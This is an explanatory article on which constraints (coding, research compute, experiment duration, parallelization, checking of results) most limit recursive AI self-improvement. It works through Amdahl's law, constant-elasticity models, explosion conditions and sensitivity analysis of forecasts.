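# How to identify the constraint that most limits recursive self-improvement in AI

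## What it means for one constraint to limit self-improvement most

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme form in which a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A milder form already exists. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the company's model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase.

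How much recursive self-improvement speeds up AI progress depends on what the research lacks. A constraint, or bottleneck, is an input or condition whose shortage slows progress. It binds if relaxing it would speed up progress now, and it is slack if relaxing it would change nothing. For example, buying more chips wouldn't help a laboratory that has idle chips but no ideas worth testing, because its binding constraint is ideas and its computing power is slack.

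### The loop

Suppose an AI system writes the code for an experiment, runs it, analyses the output and perhaps proposes what to try next. Some of this work yields better algorithms, which here include training methods, model designs and ways of preparing data. Developers can use these to train a more capable model on the same chips, or to run more copies of the model they have. Either way, the laboratory has more cognitive labour (thinking, coding and planning, whether done by people or AI) for the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

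That loop involves only software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes it from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Most of the debate concerns the software loop, because an improved model can start on research almost as soon as it exists, while chip factories take years to build.

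*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the intelligence explosion that Good considered certain might not happen, even if AI did all the research. In its model, the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If better algorithms make models much more capable, but more capable models hardly help anyone find the next algorithm, the loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. It also allows for losses along the way, since a good idea can fail in evaluation, training or deployment. A shortage at any point in the loop can therefore slow the whole loop.

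### The candidates

Researchers have proposed at least nine constraints.

- Coding. Somebody has to turn an idea into a working program and keep it working. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two or three days.
- Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Anthropic's staff, working with strong models, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so a good deal hangs on which ones they drop.
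- Research compute, the computing power that goes into experiments. To learn whether a new training method helps, a laboratory has to train models with it and without it. Automated researchers need chips to run on as well, so they compete with their own experiments for machines.
- Training compute, the computing power that goes into the models a laboratory finally produces. The research group Epoch AI points to algorithmic changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. A laboratory that cannot afford a large run gets little out of discovering one.
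- The duration of experiments that must run in sequence. The longest training runs can take three months or more. More chips do not cure this, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains: they let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but within each experiment many computations have to wait for earlier ones.
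- Data and training environments, the latter being simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives a score. The research organisation Forethought notes that examples of code are abundant and examples of good research taste are much scarcer. How much this matters is in dispute. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the market to find a way round the shortage, while Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, expects it to slow an intelligence explosion for certain.
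- Checking of results. An algorithmic change can look good in a small test and do nothing for the final model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that finding out takes a long time.
- Coordination. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, pictures one person directing AI agents. Three or four agents bring a large gain, and some people can make use of thirty or forty. Few could think up 300 tasks a day.
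- Chips and power. Research compute and training compute are both shares of a total, and the total depends on factories and electricity grids. Cleverer designers do not remove that dependence: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the manufacture of better chips as a step that nobody can speed up arbitrarily.

These constraints overlap. Better taste saves research compute because fewer experiments turn out to be pointless. More efficient algorithms make each experiment need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Ideas getting harder to find, as researchers use up the easy ones, is a different sort of obstacle because it raises the amount of every input that the next advance requires, and a laboratory cannot relieve it by buying more of any one input.

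### Three questions in one

"The bottleneck" can mean any of three things. It can be the input with the largest marginal effect today, meaning the one that would raise the rate of progress most if the laboratory had 1% more of it and the same amount of everything else. It can be the input that sets the lowest ceiling, where a ceiling is the highest rate of progress reachable if that input stays fixed and all others grow without limit. Or it can be the input that will limit progress next, once the present shortage eases.

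In a hypothetical laboratory, a typical project lasts 100 days. People spend 40 days writing code and 25 days choosing experiments and interpreting results. The other 35 days go to experiments that must run one after another. A separate team reviews the code as it arrives, without delaying anyone, and could review a quarter more code than it receives.

Coding has the largest marginal effect here. Making it 1% faster raises the laboratory's pace by about 0.4%, compared with 0.35% for running experiments and 0.25% for choosing and interpreting them. Extra reviewers would not raise the pace, because review already has spare capacity.

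The lowest ceiling comes from a different constraint, the time experiments take. Suppose that AI systems can eventually do all the human work, including review, but that nobody finds a way to shorten the experiments. A fixed number of human coders then doesn't limit the pace, because AI replaces them. The experiments still take 35 days, which limits the pace to 100/35, or about 2.9 times today's.

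Review is the next constraint. When coding becomes twice as fast, a project takes 80 days, the laboratory works at 1.25 times its old pace, and the reviewers have no spare capacity. Speeding up coding further then brings no gain until the laboratory hires more reviewers or automates their work. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code.

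Forecasters disagree about which constraint will limit progress most once coding no longer does. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), further gains in coding matter less and less because the simulated AI project runs short of research compute. Trammell gives more weight to coordination and to the sequence of experiments. He thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually limited progress more than coordination has, but that the ability to divide up work and recombine it may matter much more once automated researchers are plentiful. Both views could be right if they apply to different stages.

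### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the invented laboratory goes back to 1967, when the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented an argument about the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Let coding take 40% of research time and become 10 times faster, and assume that review keeps up. The 40 days shrink to 4, the project shrinks from 100 days to 64, and research goes 1.56 times faster. Coding that is 100 times faster gives 1.66. Instant coding gives 1.67, and no improvement in coding alone can beat that, because the other 60 days are still there. The marginal effect of coding collapses along the way: after the tenfold improvement it fills only 4 days of 64, and making it another 1% faster raises the pace by about 0.06%.

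Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in algorithms. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and that AI helps to improve only one of them. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, but progress stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that drives a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's possible performance, better code can at most double it.

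Lambert relies on Amdahl's law to argue that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. But the formula is a weak basis for such a long-range forecast because it assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that only one task's time can change.

Faster coding can change how people spend their time. If the invented laboratory's coders have little left to code and help to choose and interpret experiments instead, the 25 days spent on that work might fall to 15. The project would then take 54 days and research would go 1.85 times faster, above the supposed maximum of 1.67, although only the coding tools and people's use of their time have changed. People may also take on more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites John Gustafson's 1988 answer to Amdahl, that people with more processors tend to do more work in the same time rather than finish the same work sooner. At Anthropic,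 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the work would probably not have happened.

A laboratory's methods can also change. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a laboratory with abundant cognitive labour would reorganise its research to make use of it, running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping hopeless ones early. The 35 days in the example reflect how the laboratory works today, and such changes might reduce them.

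Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It leaves out the effort of coordination, which can grow faster than the number of workers. Ten workers form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190. The formula also leaves out new tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, presents the Amdahl picture alongside an "expanding pie", in which people keep discovering that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may then move very fast and still depend on people. Amdahl's law gives a reasonable first estimate for one tool over a few months, but a forecaster looking several years ahead needs to predict the shares themselves.

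### Forecasts and chip limits

Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that returns to research stay at recently estimated levels and that no other bottleneck emerges. The second assumption is a large one, because if the time needed to run experiments or check results becomes the limit soon after automation, the pace could jump once and then level off.

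The answer also matters for policy, most clearly when governments consider limiting the supply of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn that most proposals for governing AI focus on regulating hardware, and that such rules could quickly fall behind if software improvements alone can sustain recursive self-improvement. Whether software improvements can do so depends partly on how well cognitive labour can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading laboratories, but the two versions of their model gave divergent results.

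When a constraint takes effect matters as much as how strong the effect is. A limit on chips slows self-improvement immediately if research compute has a large marginal effect today, but does little at first and much more later if compute mainly sets a distant ceiling. Davidson thinks the distant ceiling is more likely. Under one of his assumptions, fixed compute caps software progress at about 30 times today's pace, but the cap makes little difference while cognitive labour grows to a thousand times the human contribution.

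Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could shift people's work towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If this checking were the main constraint, changing the supply of chips would be the wrong way to control the pace of self-improvement. Requiring human review would slow it directly, but would also give companies a strong reason to automate the review or do less of it.

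## Mathematical models of the research process

Amdahl's law treats research as a list of tasks with fixed durations. Economic models instead describe research by its inputs. In these models, a laboratory can partly make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. How well other inputs can replace chips determines whether a fixed stock of chips would limit progress severely, slightly or not at all.

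### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for predicting a country's output from its labour and capital. It assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In a note for Forethought, Davidson applies the formula to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the pace of software progress. Each is scaled to equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means five times today's pace. The weight α is the marginal effect of compute at today's mix of inputs. If α is 0.5, 1% more compute would raise the pace by 0.5%, and so would 1% more labour.

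The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a severe lack of the other. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory could in principle manage with only one of them.

Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches a ceiling of

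Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. With ρ = −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times. The table shows how the pace rises toward the ceiling, as a multiple of today's pace, for α = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| Cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
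| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

With ten times today's labour, the three columns show similar paces. With a thousand times, the paces for −0.2 and 0 already differ by a factor of three, so Davidson favours his own argument when he treats the cap as unimportant up to that point.

### When the loop explodes

The formula takes the amount of labour as given. In recursive self-improvement the labour comes from the software, so a second equation has to link them. Whitfill and Wu use

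dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a scaling constant and F is research effort, which they calculate with the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling research effort multiplies the pace by 1.68 instead of 2. The exponent φ describes how hard ideas are to find. Below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, and above 1 it takes less.

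Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI has just become able to replace human researchers completely. L is then the human staff plus all the AI copies the laboratory can run on its inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. If its algorithms become twice as good, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the same chips. An explosion means that the growth rate of A keeps rising even though the hardware stays the same.

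Suppose that dA/dt ends up proportional to A^p. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the doubling before. If p is 1.2, each takes 0.87 times as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If p is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long and progress slows down. An explosion therefore requires p to exceed 1, and p depends on σ:

- For σ above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1. Labour can stand in for compute, so research effort eventually grows in proportion to A.
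- For σ equal to 1, it is φ + (1 − α)λ > 1. More labour always helps, but compute accounts for a share α of research effort and does not grow.
- For σ below 1, it is φ > 1. Research effort runs into its ceiling, and after that the growth rate can rise only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

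If φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, then p is 1.2 when σ is above 1, 0.8 when σ equals 1 and 0.4 when σ is below 1. With these values, σ alone determines whether the laboratory's progress explodes or stalls. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from laboratory data and got a value well above 1 in one version of their model and around zero in the other.

These conditions describe the very long run, so they are a poor guide to the next few years. With σ = 0.99, the loop fails the test, but the ceiling is 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) times today's pace, which is too high for anyone to notice. How far progress can accelerate before the ceiling slows it down is more important in practice.

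### Factories and laboratories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers' effort cannot go far in replacing experiments. This limits the prospects for a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that such an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields it examined, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that experiments matter, though it cannot tell from this whether researchers' effort could replace them.

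Epoch AI had no good estimate of σ from AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing. In 2014, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there at 0.7. With that value, according to Epoch AI, an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

Epoch AI gives no derivation, and Davidson writes that he is not sure where the figure comes from. One way to reach it is through Whitfill and Wu's equation, in which a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the growth rate by (φ − 1 + λm)%, where m is the marginal effect of labour on research effort. If AI systems supply all the labour and start out level with today's staff, m starts at 0.5. With fairly generous values of φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.9, growth speeds up at first, since −0.3 + 0.45 is positive. But m falls as labour grows while compute stays fixed, and growth stops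 accelerating when m reaches one third. This happens after algorithms have improved about fivefold if σ = 0.7, or 32-fold if ρ = −0.2.

Epoch AI's conclusion is reasonable if 0.7 is correct. In reply, Davidson mostly questions whether a number from factories is relevant to AI research.

Estimates of σ rise when economists look at longer periods. In 2003, the economist Chad Jones suggested that this is because a firm that suddenly has more workers cannot do much with them until it gets more equipment, but in the long run people invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson adds that fast-thinking automated researchers might reinvent their methods within days or weeks. It is convincing that they would adapt faster, but the timing is a guess. New research methods also have to be tested, and if that takes experiments, the adjustment itself uses the scarce input.

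Davidson also objects to how far the formula is extrapolated. Studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He is right that nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This weakens Epoch AI's argument but doesn't support his own, because the true curve could just as easily flatten earlier than the formula predicts as later.

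Davidson's point about intelligence is stronger. The manufacturing estimates describe the effect of hiring more workers, but AI systems would also become smarter and faster. He cites eight AI researchers who compared a company whose researchers are all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers are all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times faster. That gain requires no superhuman ability, yet it is about as large as the ceiling for ρ = −0.4. The gain over a real staff would be smaller, because a real staff already includes its best people. Better researchers also exceed the ceiling only if they learn more from each experiment. If they only think of more experiments to run, they count as extra labour in the formula and the ceiling doesn't change.

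The most important reply, from Davidson, is that each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. With algorithms twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Multiplying K by A in Whitfill and Wu's equation captures this effect. Both inputs to research effort then grow with A, so research effort does too, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ. If Davidson is right, the dispute about σ hardly matters for whether the loop explodes.

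A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Whitfill and Wu build this view into a second version of their model. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments,

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a laboratory has equal amounts of both kinds of compute and can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000 and it can do 1,000 useful experiments. Better algorithms make the experiments and the full-sized model cheaper in the same proportion, so they leave E unchanged. With E fixed and σ below 1, the condition for an explosion goes back to φ > 1.

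Davidson's first answer is that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress, a claim that depends on the history of software. His second is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which in this version of the model means that x grows. The evidence on the second answer is not encouraging. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. Human researchers made those advances, and better researchers might have needed less compute, but steady growth in x remains unproven.

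Finally, Davidson argues that the formula assumes the weakest input limits progress, whereas developers need only one route to superintelligence that works. They could rely on small experiments, on AI systems that generate their own training data, or on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan. On this view, compute would be a bottleneck only if it blocked every route. This is a reasonable point, but the route that remains open must also allow enough progress. If scaffolding needs few experiments but can only make models three times more useful, it only delays the bottleneck.

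Epoch AI also argued that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. This argument is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI speeds up their research.

Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly by ruling out values that imply an implausibly low ceiling on the pace of progress with unlimited cognitive labour. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with such labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion is correspondingly wide, at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (training compute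 adjusted for better algorithms) within a year, without more hardware.

Under that definition, the disagreement over σ is narrow. If software now becomes three to four times more efficient each year, a gain of five orders of magnitude in one year requires about eight to ten times today's pace. With α = 0.5, progress can reach that pace only if σ is at least 0.75 to 0.77. Davidson's explosion is therefore impossible at the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 but possible at 0.8, at least until ideas get too hard to find. The difference between those values is too small for a study of manufacturing to settle for another industry.

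### Bob and the balance of inputs

All these ceilings assume that α is 0.5, so that compute and labour matter equally today. Davidson calls α less important for his purposes, but a commenter on his note challenged the assumption by imagining a world with today's compute and a single AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. People in that world could use the same formula, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob does. Real laboratories are already far faster than that, so the commenter asked why the same calculation should be right for them.

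The calculation goes wrong in Bob's world because his inputs are not balanced. Suppose the real world is the balanced one and has 1,000 researchers. Bob then supplies a ten-thousandth of its cognitive labour. For his world, the formula gives labour a marginal effect of 0.98 and a ceiling of about 10,000 times his pace. The formula is consistent, but it cannot be used to determine which world is balanced.

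Davidson replied that spending can help narrow down α. Bob's employer would pay nothing for more chips, because Bob cannot use the ones he has. Real laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries and also want more compute, so neither input is close to useless. This rules out extreme values of α, but it could still be 0.3 or 0.7.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who thought the programme would be maybe five times faster with ten times the compute. If ρ is −0.2, this implies an α of about 0.75 and a ceiling of 4.3 times today's pace, compared with 32 times under equal weights. The fivefold figure is one person's guess, and it may include the benefit of training larger models, which is separate from finding better algorithms. Even so, this change in α lowers the ceiling by a factor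 of about seven with ρ unchanged, so estimating the ceiling requires measuring α as carefully as σ.

The commenter's second objection was historical. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the labour of AI researchers by three or four. If the mix is balanced now and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been so scarce at the start that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. Davidson agreed that this is a good argument against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute. The argument is much weaker if the input combined with labour is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed far less.

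The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, then a staff ten times faster than OpenAI's, with everyone as good as its best researcher, should probably bring a large gain. Otherwise, the benefits of better researchers would, by coincidence, run out at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson applied the example to the near-frontier version, which implies that such slow researchers would have no use for more compute. He found this implausible and considered the example probably the best argument against that version, but not a decisive one, since a defender could accept the implication.

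### Limits on working in parallel

A laboratory with plenty of compute and researchers could still be slow. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, λ is constant, so the thousandth doubling of research effort helps as much as the first. Trammell thinks this cannot be right. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

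*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with an early form of the idea, in which a growing population of AI researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first, so each further task would be harder to divide. His July 2026 theory adds a limit. At any moment, effective research input is the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount of work that the laboratory can divide, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

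Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast this technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The limit makes no difference, and the conventional result survives.
- It improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
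- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Economists usually check historical data to see whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If they have not, the loop will not explode in Trammell's model either, but if they have, that does not show that it will explode, because the data come from a period when, in his view, coordination was seldom the main limit.

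Automation might also raise the limit. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs, without the years of training that people need. Trammell expects a large jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, though this would not by itself make the number keep growing. Identical copies also share their blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied, and notes that smarter individual systems could speed up research even if larger teams do not.

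In the two-input model, the marginal effects of compute and labour on the pace of progress always add up to λ, so at least one of them is substantial. A laboratory at Trammell's limit would instead gain little from adding either chips or researchers. If it observed this, the model would be missing an input. No one has yet measured where the limit lies, although Trammell proposes experiments with growing teams of agents.

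### Efficiency and capability

Whitfill and Wu begin when AI can do all the work of a researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the period before that, when AI can do only some research tasks. He separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. A model without this distinction implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

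The tasks in Tadepalli's model are complements, and people concentrate on the ones that AI cannot do. If AI performs a share a of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research capacity reaches at most

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could achieve alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0, the ceiling is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 10 when it does 90%, exactly as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceilings are about 6 and 370.

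Complementarity no longer rules out an explosion, because the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 stops the loop unless ideas get easier to find, because the scarce input is always equally necessary. In Tadepalli's model, the part of research that needs people keeps shrinking. An explosion requires it to shrink fast enough, but not to reach zero. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the whole economy if tasks are automated fast enough. Their model also lets higher output pay for more research, so it does not describe a loop that runs on software alone.

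Improving only AI's efficiency or only its capability is not enough to keep accelerating research. If AI only becomes more efficient, it finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. When capability alone improves, the laboratory spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. For example, if its chips can run the equivalent of ten researchers for every human researcher, total research capacity cannot exceed 11 times that of the humans alone, even if AI can do nearly every task.

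Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns to research, which measure how many times something doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For progress to accelerate, returns must be above 1 for both efficiency and the human ceiling, which rises with capability, so acceleration depends on the lower of the two returns.

For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth in what AI can do per unit of compute, about 2.5 times a year, with growth in research staff, about 2.4 times a year. The returns are the ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors, which is 1.07, barely enough. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI system completes it half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He estimates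 that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives returns of 3.45.

Efficiency therefore appears to be the tighter constraint. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower returns in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

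The result for capability depends on the strong assumption that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. METR's tasks are software and research problems, and the fit uses only 96 of them. Choosing a research direction may take an experienced person ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If AI is slow to acquire that kind of judgement, the set of tasks left for people will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests, and capability could become the tighter constraint.

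The efficiency estimate has a different weakness. It attributes all past progress to growth in staff, although laboratories were also expanding their research compute. If compute and labour contributed equally, and compute grew by a factor of three to four a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the returns fall from 1.07 to between 0.82 and 0.94. That is before accounting for compute no longer growing in a software intelligence explosion.

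Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs automated researchers but, as he acknowledges, leaves out the compute that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference compute and experiment compute as separate inputs, either of which could become a bottleneck. A laboratory could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions, with AI researchers that are efficient and can do almost every task, but those researchers might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

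## Sensitivity analysis of forecasting models

Nobody knows the right values of most of the numbers in these models, including σ and the returns to research. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a forecast changes when those numbers change. The number that changes the forecast most is often not the main constraint on progress. Some numbers in a model are amounts of a research input, such as chips or researchers. Others are parameters, which describe how research works, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. A forecast can depend heavily on a parameter without showing which input a laboratory is short of.

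### Changing one number at a time

The simplest method is to change one number, leave the rest alone and compare the forecasts. AI Futures Project published a forecast small enough to do by hand in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026). It concerns the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait in months is then

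D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would bring and D is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, takes u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which gives 21 months. With D = 3.5, his reading of Anthropic's staff surveys, the wait falls to 15 months. With U = 32, the median in the group's full model, it rises to 25. With u = 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it rises to 44.

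The ranking of parameters depends on which values the analyst tries. Today's uplift seems to matter most only because 1.04 is an extreme value and the other alternatives are moderate. With u = 1.5, the wait is 26 months, about the same as with the higher threshold.

Varying one assumption at a time can also miss a constraint. Suppose research accelerates sharply only if AI becomes good at choosing experiments and the laboratory also finds a way to shorten them. If the starting forecast assumes that neither happens, changing either assumption alone leaves the forecast unchanged, so both look irrelevant.

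### Marginal effects and the starting point

A marginal effect is the same method with a change of 1%, so the analyst no longer has to choose a range. The result still depends on the starting point. In the constant-elasticity formula, with research compute fixed at today's level, the marginal effect of compute is

α / (α + (1 − α)L^ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the elasticity of output with respect to compute is 0.50 at today's level of cognitive labour. If compute stays fixed, it rises to 0.72 with 10 times as much labour and 0.86 with 100 times as much, while the elasticity with respect to labour falls from 0.50 to 0.28 and then 0.14. An analyst who looked only at today's laboratory would conclude that compute and labour were equally limiting, but a laboratory with 100 times the labour would gain about six times as much from 1% more compute as from 1% more labour.

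With ρ = −0.2, compute's marginal effect rises only to 0.72 when labour increases 100-fold, and with ρ = 0 it stays at 0.50. All three versions start with compute and labour having equal marginal effects, so even a perfect measurement of today's marginal effects could not distinguish between them.

The marginal effects in the formula depend on the ratio of labour to compute, so they don't change if both grow tenfold. Thomas Kwa simulated this ratio in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In his simulations, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today when automation comes quickly, but about the same amount when AI reaches 99% automation of AI research around 2034. Compute could therefore become the main constraint on a fast path but not on a slow one, even if the underlying research process is the same.

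### Monte Carlo sampling and Sobol indices

Monte Carlo sampling varies all the uncertain inputs at once by drawing a random value for each, running the model, and repeating this thousands of times. The results show how likely each outcome is, given the ranges assumed for the inputs. They include combinations that changing one input at a time would miss, such as good experiment selection together with short experiments. However, the spread of results does not show which input caused it.

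Variance-based analysis divides up the spread. Its standard measures carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If Y is the forecast and X_i is one of the uncertain numbers, the first-order Sobol index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for X_i, the analyst fixes X_i at some value, lets the other inputs vary and averages the forecasts. The analyst repeats this for other values of X_i, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the forecasts. An index of 0.6 means that learning the true value of X_i would, on average, remove 60% of the variance in the forecasts.

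A large index doesn't mean that an input limits progress. Suppose that

log progress = 0.45k + 0.55l

where k and l are the logarithms of a laboratory's future compute and labour. They are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.3. Compute contributes 0.45² × 1² = 0.2025 to the variance and labour contributes 0.55² × 0.3² = 0.0272, so compute explains 88% of it. Yet 1% more labour raises progress by 0.55%, and 1% more compute raises it by only 0.45%. A forecaster should find out how much compute the laboratory will have. A manager who can get 1% more of either at the same cost should hire.

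If the forecaster were just as unsure about labour, with a standard deviation of 1, compute's share would fall to 40%, even though the laboratory would be the same.

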